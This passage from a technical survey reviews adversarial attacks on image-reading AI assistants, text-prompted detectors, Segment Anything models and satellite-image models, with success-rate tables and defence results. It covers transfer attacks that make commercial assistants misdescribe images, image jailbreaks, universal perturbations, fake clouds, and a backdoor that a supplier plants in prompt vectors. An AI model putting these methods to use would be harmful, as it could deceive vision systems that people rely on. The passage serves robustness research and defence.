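|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
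| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The GPT-5.6 models resisted all three attacks better than GPT-5.5 did. Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to fool than Opus 4.8, but not harder than the older Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash was no harder to fool than its predecessors. With 1,000 pairs, each attack success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The drop for GPT-5.6 is too large to be sampling noise, but the small rise for Gemini could be.

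The improvement in GPT-5.6 also looks larger with older attacks, so a company that tested its new model only with last year's attacks would overestimate its progress. From GPT-5.5 to the average of the three GPT-5.6 models, the success rate of the older MPCAttack fell by more than a third, from 45.3% to 28.8%, while IAU-FOA's fell by about 15%, from 69.6% to 58.9%.

The August test is also a fairer trial of IAU-FOA, because Jia and colleagues had not used the five new models to choose its settings. Even so, IAU-FOA's average lead over MPCAttack was larger on these models than on the earlier six, 21.5 points compared with 16.1.

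Wang, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern over a longer period. PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, and M-Attack's fell from 68.1% to 23.0%. PRAF-Attack's rate also fell from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, but it rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. OpenAI's models have become harder to fool with CLIP-based attacks, but other companies' models have not consistently done so.

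These tests cannot show why the attacks became less successful. OpenAI may have trained its models to resist attacks, or switched to an encoder less like CLIP. If it switched encoders, an attacker could regain some of the lost success by using surrogates closer to the new one.

### Simple filters

An assistant could try to remove a small perturbation by compressing or blurring every image before reading it. Jia and colleagues tested six such filters on the six earlier models, with 100 pairs per model. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

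| Filter | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits per channel) | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

JPEG compression does little to stop these attacks because it mainly discards fine detail, while the attacks are meant to add the broader shapes and textures of the target. Reducing the number of colour levels also fails. With 4 bits, each channel has 16 levels, spaced 17 units apart on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation of 16 units is nearly as large as this spacing, so it usually moves a pixel to the neighbouring level and survives the rounding.

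The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes but keeps patterns that extend over several pixels. It worked about as well as ComDefend and DISCO, two neural networks trained to clean attacked images. DISCO reconstructs each pixel's original colour from the features around it, but IAU-FOA still succeeded more often after DISCO than M-Attack-V2 did after JPEG compression. Diffusion-based purifiers, which add noise and then remove it, are a more elaborate version of the same defence.

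Filters therefore make attacks harder, but these figures overstate their protection. The attackers computed the perturbations without accounting for the filters. An attacker who expects a median filter can include one in the search, just as IAU-FOA already includes changes in brightness and colour. The test also counted a filter as successful whenever the assistant stopped describing the target, even if it still failed to report the real object. It did not measure how much the filters harm descriptions of ordinary images, where a 3 × 3 median filter can erase small text or distant objects.

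### Why some attacks do not transfer

Other research suggests that image attacks on assistants hardly transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues computed images meant to make an assistant comply with harmful requests and tested them on more than 40 open models. The images worked on the model or models used to compute them, but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. They partly transferred only between nearly identical models, such as different stages of one model's training.

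*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes the explanation that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but attacks on a model's internal representation cannot unless the two models' representations are aligned. For example, suppose model A computes v·(Wx), and model B uses a rotated representation RWx but undoes the rotation afterwards, so that it computes (Rv)·(RWx). The two models give the same output for every input x. Adding δ to the input changes both outputs by v·Wδ, so the attack transfers perfectly. But adding a vector d to the internal representation changes A's output by v·d and B's by (Rv)·d, and these two changes may be unrelated if R is an arbitrary rotation.

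One explanation for why image jailbreaks can fail to transfer is that they attack the language model's representations, even though the image is an input to the assistant. The language model inside the assistant receives the image only as a set of vectors, and the jailbreak works only if those vectors make that particular language model comply. Gupta and colleagues supported this explanation with experiments on image classifiers and language models, where attacks on representations worked on the original model but failed on others. They also found that image jailbreaks could transfer between assistants whose language models received sufficiently similar image vectors.

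The success of O-Attack and IAU-FOA fits this account fairly well. These attacks change what the picture appears to show, and image models trained by different companies have all learned to recognize sheep and boats. Once the encoder's features describe sheep, the language model processes them as usual. The CKA measurements also support this account, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because CKA ignores rotations. Models A and B in the example would get a perfect score of 1 even though attacks on their representations do not transfer. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that CKA similarity alone does not show that a perturbation will work on another model.

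Attacks may also fail to transfer because they fit their surrogate models too closely. UltraBreak (2026) varies the image during the search and targets the meaning of a response instead of its exact words, and its jailbreaks transferred better than those of earlier gradient-based methods. The failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found therefore partly reflect the limits of 2024 attacks rather than a lasting property of assistants. Adding variation and loosening the goal in similar ways also improved attacks on image descriptions.

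Perturbations designed to work on many images also seem to transfer. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes one perturbation per target, meant to work on any photograph. This is harder than altering a single image, because the attack cannot use that image's particular shadows or shapes. On photographs not used in the search, the success rate exceeded that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. An attacker with such a perturbation could apply it to new images immediately, while O-Attack needs about four minutes of computing per image on a consumer graphics card.

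For a system that identifies vehicles in images, wrong descriptions matter more than jailbreaks, and wrong descriptions are what transfers best.

### Small images, exact pixels and large budgets

Most of these results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. Jia and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, as did Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels, and an assistant may shrink or split it before reading it. The attackers also submitted the altered files directly. Direct submission is realistic for uploads to a website, but an image captured by a camera would also be affected by noise, blur and the lighting of the scene.

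The usual budget of 16/255 is large. VISTA's images typically differed from the originals by 8 units per value on the 0–255 scale, which can show as texture in smooth areas such as sky. With smaller changes, success depends heavily on the model. At 8/255, VISTA succeeded on 82% of pairs with GPT-5 and 46% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but on at most 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 4/255, the budget at which white-box attacks reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%, respectively.

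Even these figures come from a lenient test, since Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted similarity scores of 0.3 or more as successes. At a threshold of 0.5, success at 16/255 fell from 97% to 69% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three human raters who judged 300 responses gave VISTA an overall success rate of 77.7%, close to the judge model's 79.3%, but they too were judging whether the answer matched the target's general meaning.

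A failed attack in one laboratory is also weak evidence that a model is safe. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, M-Attack succeeded on 9% of image pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite a lenient success threshold. Three other teams used stricter thresholds and measured success rates of 42% to 45% for the same attack on Claude 4.6. The teams used different surrogates, prompts and image pairs, and none of their papers explains the gap.

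Keeping a model secret does little by itself to protect it. In one version of VISTA, the attacker first covers parts of the image and asks the commercial assistant what it sees, to find the regions that matter most. In another, the attacker asks Qwen3-VL, an open model, the same questions and does not contact the commercial assistant until the final test. Questioning the commercial assistant first raised the success rate by only four to six percentage points.

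## Attacks on text-prompted detectors and segmentation models

A system that follows a vehicle or counts people needs each object's location, which a description of the image does not provide. Open-vocabulary detectors draw a box around whatever a phrase names, and Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3) trace an object's outline. The user chooses the phrase, point or box when running the model, so an attacker may have to alter the image without knowing the prompt.

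### How a prompt selects an object

An open-vocabulary detector computes features rₖ for many candidate regions and compares each with the embedding t of the user's text. It reports region k if the similarity sim(rₖ, t) exceeds a threshold. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2025) describes how Grounding DINO encodes the image and text separately, combines their features in further layers, and then uses the text to help select candidate regions. OWL-ViT adapts CLIP-style image-text encoders to detection, while YOLO-World uses a convolutional network for speed. An attacker can corrupt the image features in general, or lower only the similarity between one kind of object and its name.

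SAM runs its image encoder once per image, without the prompt. A mask decoder then combines the image features with a point or box and gives every pixel a score. The pixels with positive scores form the mask, which has no label. SAM 2 extends this to video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model stores features of recent frames in a memory bank to help it find the object in later frames.

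SAM 3 also accepts a noun phrase and outlines every matching object. To do this it estimates whether the concept is present in the picture at all. As Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, explain, the final score of candidate mask i is

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p),

where ℓᵢ is the candidate's own score, p is the presence score for the whole image, and σ converts each to a probability. In their tests, SAM 3 kept a mask if sᵢ was above 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9 for the candidate and 0.95 for presence, the product is 0.86. If an attacker lowers the presence probability to 0.5, no candidate can pass, however clear it is. One number could thus erase every vehicle from the output.

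### From SAM to the video memory of SAM 2

The first attack on SAM tried to make a mask disappear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, pushed every pixel score yⱼ down to −10, a typical value for background, by minimizing

Σⱼ (max(yⱼ, −10) + 10)².

The maximum stops the attack from optimizing pixels that are already background. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the intersection over union between the original and new masks to 0.05. The attack could usually also make SAM produce a mask chosen by the attacker.

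A perturbation computed for one point worked less well when the user clicked elsewhere, leaving an overlap of 0.42. Computing it for 100 points at once reduced the overlap to 0.12, and 400 points reduced it to 0.10, so the attacker did not need to guess where the user would click.

DarkSAM (2024) attacks SAM with a universal perturbation. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that, with a perturbation budget of 10/255, it cut SAM's accuracy on two video collections by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. They attribute the difference to the first-frame prompt, which keeps guiding SAM 2, and to its memory, which supplies features from other frames. SAM 2 still segmented the object well when they altered a single frame in the middle of a video, but not when they altered the earlier frames whose features were in memory.

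The UAP-SAM2 attack adds the same perturbation to every frame of any video. The perturbation makes objects resemble background to the mask decoder and moves the image features away from their original values. It also makes the features of consecutive frames as different as possible, so that the memory of one frame misleads the model about the next. To avoid dependence on a particular prompt, the search for the perturbation divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.

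UAP-SAM2 reduced the smallest SAM 2 model's average overlap with the true masks to 38% across three video datasets, compared with 59% for DarkSAM. SAM 2 models averaged over 76% without an attack, so the model kept about half of its accuracy under UAP-SAM2, though a stronger search for perturbations might have reduced it further. Perturbations tailored to individual frames at 8/255 did less damage to this model than the universal perturbation at 10/255, although tailoring normally gives an attacker a large advantage.

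### Two universal attacks on SAM 3

Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), from August 2026, learns one perturbation from 100 images, each with up to four phrases naming something in it. The search lowers the scores sᵢ of the top ten candidates, shrinks the surviving masks, moves them off the objects, and pushes the image features away from their original values. Wang and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which rises when a model finds more of the objects with accurate masks and falls when it produces false ones. They averaged AP over five benchmarks, using 100 images from each.

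| Version of the attack | Mask AP (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.4 |
| Full attack at 8/255 | 18.7 |
| Full attack at 4/255 | 56.7 |
| Full attack at 16/255 | 5.8 |
| Presence score as the only score target | 57.3 |
| Candidates' own scores as the only score target | 37.5 |
| One phrase per training image | 46.0 |
| Two phrases per training image | 37.2 |
| Four phrases, shuffled between images | 27.7 |

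Attacking the presence score alone worked poorly. Lowering its probability below 0.5 would have removed every mask, so an AP of 57.3% means that the perturbation rarely did this on new images. GRAT, an older attack not designed for SAM 3, reduced AP to 21.8% under the same conditions, almost as far as UCD did. The UCD component that disturbs image features mattered most. SAM 3's new decision step is an additional target, but the model's main weakness seems to be one it shares with other public encoders.

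The same perturbation reduced the AP of SAM 3.1 from 45.8% to 13.7%. Wang and colleagues describe this as black-box transfer, but the two models share a design and a prompt interface, so it is closer to transfer between versions of the same model. Transfer to video was weaker. Altering only the first of 15 frames lowered AP on the rest by 4.0 points, and altering the first 14 lowered AP on the last frame by 10.4 points.

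In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues present AdvPCS, which targets text, point and box prompts together. To find the prompts that are hardest to attack, they reword the phrase with a language model, shift the point left or right within the object, and enlarge the box by 15% or 30%, then keep the highest-scoring variant of each prompt type. They then search for a perturbation that lowers both the presence probability and the candidates' probabilities to about 1%. The table shows SAM 3's average overlap with the true masks, in per cent, at a budget of 10/255.

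| Prompt | Images, no attack | Images, attacked | Video, no attack | Video, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 87.5 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| Point | 73.8 | 0.4 | 74.7 | 7.5 |
| Box | 87.6 | 5.4 | 83.9 | 35.3 |

The text results come from SA-CO, the dataset that supplied the training images, while the point and box results are averages over three other datasets, so the comparison favours the attack on text. Box prompts were the hardest to attack, especially in video, presumably because a box gives the model the object's position and size. However, someone or something must find the object before drawing the box, and if another detector does this, the attacker can attack that detector instead.

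The two SAM 3 studies report very different results for the older UAP-SAM2. In the UCD comparison, it lowered AP only from 59.4% to 56.8%. In the AdvPCS comparison, it lowered the average overlap on images from 81.7% to 11.6%. The studies used different metrics and budgets, but they differed more in how many updates they gave the attack. In the UCD comparison, Wang and colleagues allowed each attack two updates on each of 100 images, or 200 in all. The AdvPCS team, which also designed UAP-SAM2, used 1,500 frames for 15 rounds, or about 22,500 updates.

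### Defences that cost more than the attack

Wang and colleagues tried three defences against UCD. The first prompted SAM 3 for the same object in four wordings, such as "all trucks" and "a photo of trucks", and kept masks with a high average score. This reduced SAM 3's AP on unaltered images from 59.4% to 16.6%, below its AP under attack without the defence. With the defence, AP under attack fell to 2.0%.

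The second defence retrained the layers that match text to image on both clean and attacked pictures, leaving the image encoder unchanged. AP without an attack stayed at 60.6%, but the original perturbation still cut it to 20.8%. Wang and colleagues then computed a new perturbation against the retrained model, but this adaptive attack cut AP only to 32.3%. An attacker who knows the defence can reuse the old perturbation, so the retrained model's AP under attack is at most 20.8%. The weaker adaptive result suggests that the search for a new perturbation stopped too early.

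For video, they used a filter that discarded objects whose scores or outlines were unstable from frame to frame. With one altered frame, the filter reduced the loss in AP from 4.0 points to 2.5, but it did so by lowering AP on clean video from 47.5% to 31.4%. Under attack, SAM 3 scored 28.9% with the filter and 43.5% without it, so it is better to leave the filter off even when an attack is certain.

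AdvPCS and UAP-SAM2 tested two other measures, corrupting the input and removing some of the model's weights. Neither is a serious defence. SAM 3's overlap on clean video fell from about 70% to 40% under simulated spatter and colour saturation at the highest severity, while its overlap on attacked video stayed below 15% throughout. These figures are more useful as a baseline for natural shift, since they show that a faint perturbation harms SAM 3 far more than heavy but undirected corruption.

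### Large detectors with fixed categories

Detectors that choose from a fixed list of categories have received much more testing. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented a white-box attack called AFOG in 2025. It learns a perturbation P together with a map A that gives each pixel a weight, and combines them as

x′ = Π(x + A ⊙ P),

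where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and Π keeps the result within the budget, here 8/255. The map concentrates the attack on the pixels where it does most damage, which sometimes lie in the background. It made the attack about 15% more effective on average than the same attack without it.

Yahn and colleagues used AFOG to attack twelve transformers on COCO, with ten steps per image. The basic version corrupts the boxes and labels, another is designed to make all objects vanish, and a third creates false detections. Before the attack, the models' average precision ranged from 42.1% to 62.9%. For every model, at least one version reduced it to 5.1% or less. EVA, a foundation model with over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1% to 12.2% under the basic version and to 4.1% under the vanishing version. EVA's size mainly slowed the attack, which took 54 seconds per image, compared with 1.5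 for the smallest model.

The most accurate detector, DETA, kept 25.6% under the basic version of the attack but only 3.7% under the vanishing version, so testing the basic version alone would have made it look relatively robust.

Grounding DINO extends DINO, a detector in this family, so it probably has the same weakness. AFOG's results do not prove this, because none of the twelve models tested took text prompts.

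### Little direct evidence on open-vocabulary detectors

The evidence on text-prompted detectors is thin, but at first sight it suggests that they resist attack well. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models against perturbations of 10/255 computed on groups of two to four surrogate detectors. Grounding DINO, which was not a surrogate, lost 4% to 9% of its average precision, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. Older detectors that had also not served as surrogates often lost 15% to 25%. Objects under 32 by 32 pixels were easier to hide. Grounding DINO lost 12% to 17% on these, which matters for overhead imagery, where vehicles may cover few pixels.

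However, the attack behind these figures was weak. With full access to DETR, an early detection transformer, it removed only 8% of the model's average precision, while AFOG removed 90% with a smaller budget. Nguyen and colleagues' result therefore shows that Grounding DINO withstands a weak attack made without full access to the model, but not whether it would withstand a strong one.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attacked Grounding DINO and YOLO-World directly. For each model, they trained one square patch to hide people by minimizing the highest similarity between any image region and the word "person". They pasted the patch digitally onto the middle of each person and made its sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. If the box is twice as tall as it is wide, the patch covers an eighth of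 it. Because any patch covers part of the body, they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. The table shows the percentage of these pictures in which the trained patch hid the person from the model.

| Model | Type | 331 pictures like those in training | 999 street scenes from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed categories | 78.3 | 86.1 |
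| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed categories | 61.9 | 80.4 |
| Grounding DINO, tiny | Open vocabulary | 63.6 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO, base | Open vocabulary | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| YOLO-World | Open vocabulary | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | Small assistant | 57.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Small assistant | 20.1 | 39.7 |

Grounding DINO was about as vulnerable as conventional detectors. YOLO-World was much less vulnerable, but that result is based on one patch and one objective. Neither this study nor the one by Nguyen and colleagues tested OWL-ViT.

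The type of failure also changed with the setting. On pictures like those in training, the patch caused the tiny Grounding DINO to return no box in 49.4% of cases. In the street scenes, it returned no box in only 8.8% of cases, drew a box that matched neither the person nor the patch in 36.7%, and boxed the patch itself in 16.6%. Liang and colleagues consider a wrong box more dangerous than a missing one, because software can detect when a detector returns nothing. That holds only if the software has other evidence that a person is there. For a camera watching an empty road, no box is the normal result, so a person the detector missed could pass unnoticed.

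### Errors from wording and new scenes

Text-prompted detectors also make errors without being attacked, so measuring an attack's effect requires subtracting those errors. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, measured how much accuracy depends on wording by keeping the images, categories and models fixed and changing only the phrase, for example from "bicycle" to "bike" or "bicycles". The table gives average precision in per cent for 30 COCO categories, with each category's worst and best wording, and the gap between them. The last column gives the gap on LVIS, which has rarer categories.

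| Detector | Worst wording | Average | Best wording | Gap | Gap on LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 60.4 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 23.4 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 47.9 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 78.9 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| OWLv2 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

In one image, OWL-ViT proposed the same box for "human" and "person" but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person", so only "person" counted as a detection at a threshold of 0.1. A small perturbation could push a score across such a threshold as easily as a synonym does. Thakur and Singhal used the correct answers to pick the best wording, so it would not be known in advance. Combining several wordings helped in some cases, but no method of combining them was best for every detector and dataset.

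The detectors also missed more people in new scenes, even without a patch. YOLO-World found 75% of people in Liang and colleagues' street scenes, compared with 97% in pictures like those in training. The base version of Grounding DINO fell from 99% to 91%. YOLO-World resisted the patch best of the detectors but lost more accuracy than Grounding DINO when the scene changed, another case where robustness to attack did not come with robustness to natural shift.

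### Does a free choice of prompt protect the user?

Keeping the prompt secret offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights, because damage to the image features affects the output whatever the prompt is. If the damage depends on the prompt, the attacker can train on more prompts. The UCD attack was much stronger with four phrases per image than with one, and it still worked when the phrases did not match the images.

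Rewording a prompt can weaken an attack fitted to one phrase, but it can also strengthen it. When Liang and colleagues kept the patch for InternVL3-2B and reworded the request, the patch's success rate fell from 57.7% to as low as 28.0%. With MiniCPM-V 4.6, another small assistant, rewording raised the rate from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%. They did not repeat the experiment with Grounding DINO or YOLO-World. A user cannot tell beforehand which wording will help, and with Grounding DINO a poor choice can lower performance by over 20 points even without an attack.

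Free-form text prompts increase exposure to attack mainly by making one public model useful for many jobs, so a single perturbation for SAM 3 can disrupt both a system that detects trucks and one that detects people. Attackers can also target the extra components, such as the presence score and the match between region and text, but so far these have added less vulnerability than the shared encoder.

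Prompts can also be tampered with before the system is in use. Users often adapt a detector to their own pictures by training a few extra prompt vectors while leaving its weights unchanged, and may pay an outside company to do it. Raj and Arora showed that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in those vectors. In their test on a vehicle dataset, a patch with a tenth of an object's height and width made Grounding DINO misclassify 79% of other vehicles as buses. On clean pictures, the tampered model was more accurate than the original (64.9% compared with 61.5%), so it would have scored higher on an ordinary acceptance test.

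Rewording the prompt did weaken this attack. Its success rate fell to 71% when the user typed "Buses" instead of "Bus", to 49% with "Omnibus", and to 4% with "A Bus". Raj and Arora suspect that the backdoor was overfitted to the exact word, and expect that a supplier could restore it by training on several wordings, but they did not test this.

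## Tests on satellite and aerial image models

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP performed poorly on satellite images, and several groups have since trained foundation models on images taken from above. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into three kinds. Masked-image models, such as SatMAE and ScaleMAE, learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, and users then add an output layer for their own task. RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP apply CLIP's method to overhead images and their captions. Assistants such as GeoChat answer questions about overhead images in free text. These assistants usually keep the weights of their image encoder fixed, so even one specialized for satellite images may use a general-purpose encoder.

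### What changes when the camera looks down

Objects in satellite and aerial images can cover very few pixels. A car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers about 1,000 pixels at 10 centimetres per pixel, but only 18 at 75 centimetres per pixel. A single 30-metre pixel covers the area of 90 such cars. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) uses datasets at all three resolutions. When an object covers few pixels, a model has to rely more on the surroundings. Images taken from above also have no fixed "up", so the same vehicle can point in any direction.

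Many satellites record more than the three colours of an ordinary photograph. The extra bands make it harder to hide something on the ground, because paint that matches the soil in visible light may stand out in near-infrared. But they could help an attacker who can edit the image file. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 652,288 values, compared with 150,528 for three colours, and the attacker can combine more small changes.

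Satellite orbits are predictable, so people on the ground can often work out when the next pass is due and cover or move things beforehand. Most opponents can change the scene but not the image file. They can use paint or a tarpaulin to alter a few pixels drastically, but they cannot spread a faint pattern over the whole picture. In the attacks below, however, all four research teams edited the image files, which corresponds to an attacker who supplies the images or has broken into the system that stores or transmits them.

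### Clouds, blur and other natural shifts

Earlier robustness studies, including a 2023 benchmark by Shaohui Mei, Jiawei Lian and colleagues, covered classifiers and detectors built for a single task. REOBench, by Li and colleagues, extended such testing to foundation models. They applied twelve disturbances, each at five strengths, to high-resolution optical images. The disturbances included cloud, haze, blur, noise, missing strips of data, compression and rotation. They tested the models on six tasks: scene classification, segmentation, object detection, captioning, question answering and finding an object from a description.

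They measured robustness as

Δ = accuracy on clean images − average accuracy over the disturbances.

REOBench tests robustness to natural shift and is not adversarial in the strict sense, because Δ averages over changes chosen without reference to the model. The table gives scene-classification accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | Kind | Clean | Average over disturbances | Motion blur |
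|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | Masked-image | 84.6 | 55.3 | 23.5 |
| SatMAE++ | Masked-image | 91.4 | 67.5 | 29.4 |
| RemoteCLIP, ViT-L | CLIP-style | 95.5 | 90.3 | 74.5 |
| GeoRSCLIP, ViT-L | CLIP-style | 97.4 | 91.8 | 71.0 |
| GeoChat | Assistant | 65.9 | 61.7 | 48.7 |
| VHM | Assistant | 80.6 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that masked-image models depend on fine local detail because they learn to reconstruct it, while matching pictures to text teaches a model broader meaning. The advantage of training with text depends on the task, however. In segmentation, disturbing the images lowered ScaleMAE's score from 68.9% to 60.0% and the smaller GeoRSCLIP's from 51.4% to 46.3%. GeoRSCLIP lost less, but ScaleMAE was still far more accurate on the disturbed images.

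A small Δ can also mean that a model makes little use of the image. The assistant LHRS-Bot answered 35.72% of questions correctly on clean images and exactly the same percentage under seven of the nine disturbances used for that task. Li and colleagues count this as low sensitivity to corruption, but the identical scores suggest that the answers hardly depended on the image.

Network size had mixed effects. In classification, the larger versions of RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP lost 5.4 points on average, and the smaller versions lost 8.1. In segmentation, the larger versions lost more, 7.1 points compared with 5.2. They also lost more points in detection, but they started from a higher score, and both sizes lost about 9% of their starting score. The larger networks also divided the image into patches 14 pixels wide instead of 32, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

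### Making an assistant describe a different place

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, tested whether transfer attacks on commercial assistants also work on overhead images. Like O-Attack and IAU-FOA, their attack starts from public CLIP encoders and pulls the features of one picture toward those of another. It minimizes

[1 − cos(z, zₜ)] + 0.5 · [1 − average of cos(pᵢ, rᵢ)],

averaged over five encoders. Here z and zₜ are the class tokens of the attacked and target pictures, pᵢ is a patch of the attacked picture, and rᵢ is a mixture of the target patches that pᵢ most resembles. The attack uses only half of the patches, choosing those that receive much attention and whose attention strongly affects the similarity to the target. At every step it also cuts the attacked picture into blocks and shuffles them.

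Fu and colleagues formed 500 pairs of overhead images from two collections and attacked each pair in both directions, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack counted as successful if a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. The table gives the average success rate over both directions, in per cent.

| Assistant | FOA-Attack | SSA-CWA | GeoThreat |
|---|---|---|---|
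| InstructBLIP | 63.4 | 68.5 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.1 | 51.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.1 | 67.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.0 | 34.5 | 60.3 |
| GeoChat (overhead images) | 42.9 | 50.2 | 73.5 |
| TeoChat (overhead images) | 57.4 | 60.1 | 71.7 |

No pair passed the test without an attack, so accidental matches do not inflate these figures. The success rate does depend on the choice of pictures. On GPT-5-mini, GeoThreat succeeded 50.0% of the time in one direction and 70.6% in the other.

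SSA-CWA, from 2023, beat the newer FOA-Attack on every assistant. Fu and colleagues attribute this to SSA-CWA's shuffling of image blocks, which GeoThreat also uses. Shuffling may also explain most of GeoThreat's lead. In the harder direction on GPT-5-mini, GeoThreat succeeded 42.2% of the time when it matched only the class tokens, compared with 8.8% for an older attack that matched whole-picture embeddings on the same five encoders. Adding patch matching raised GeoThreat's success rate only to 50.0%. Shuffling may suit overhead images especially well, because a fixed layout carries less information in a picture of fields or rooftops than in a portrait.

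### Artificial clouds and heat patterns

An attacker can also disguise the change as something that belongs in the picture. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, drew clouds and haze on images to mislead assistants that look up reference texts before they answer. Such a system compares the embedding of the picture with those of many stored texts and gives the closest ones to the assistant. The attack, CloudWeb, computes

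x′ = (1 − A) ⊙ [(1 − β)x + βC] + A ⊙ C,

where A is the opacity of the cloud at each pixel, β the strength of the haze and C the cloud's colour. An evolutionary search adjusts five settings, including opacity, edge softness and the random seed for the cloud's shape. It keeps those that bring the picture closer to texts about weather and move it away from texts about the actual scene. The search needs the encoder's outputs but not its gradients.

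Han and colleagues tested 700 queries from seven datasets. The table shows the percentage of queries for which a text about weather appeared among the top five results.

| Encoder used for retrieval | No attack | Clouds with fixed settings | Clouds optimized for this encoder | Clouds optimized for GeoRSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.7 | 16.4 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.9 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 18.1 |
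| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 23.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.9 | 22.1 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 19.9 | 26.9 |

Clouds designed for GeoRSCLIP worked better against three of the encoders than clouds designed for those encoders themselves. An attack with direct access to an encoder should do at least as well as one transferred from another encoder, so the search for the direct attacks must have stopped too early. RemoteCLIP's 8.6% therefore makes it look more resistant than it is.

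A text about clouds correctly matches a picture that now contains a cloud. The attack does harm when such texts replace information about the scene and the assistant repeats them. Han and colleagues tested this only on the 303 queries where the attack on GeoRSCLIP had worked. Qwen2.5-VL gave a new, weather-related answer in 172 of these cases, about a quarter of the original 700 queries, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 86. The assistants were prompted to use both the image and the texts, so the visible clouds may account for some of these answers.

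Of 30 people who looked at one of the altered images, 21 judged the clouds to be artificial. The cloud pattern still put weather texts in the top five for 37% to 43% of queries after JPEG compression, resizing or mild blur.

In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) used a similar disguise for infrared images, in which brightness represents heat. They used a CLIP model adapted to infrared to compute one universal perturbation that resembles warm and cool air mixing. It changed the predicted scene in 48.5% of 9,720 images, averaged over five CLIP-style encoders, including the one used to compute it. Simulated air turbulence with no optimization changed it in 33.6%. These rates count every changed prediction, even if the original one was wrong. The perturbation budget was 100/255, far above the usual limit. At 20/255, the average was 12.9%.

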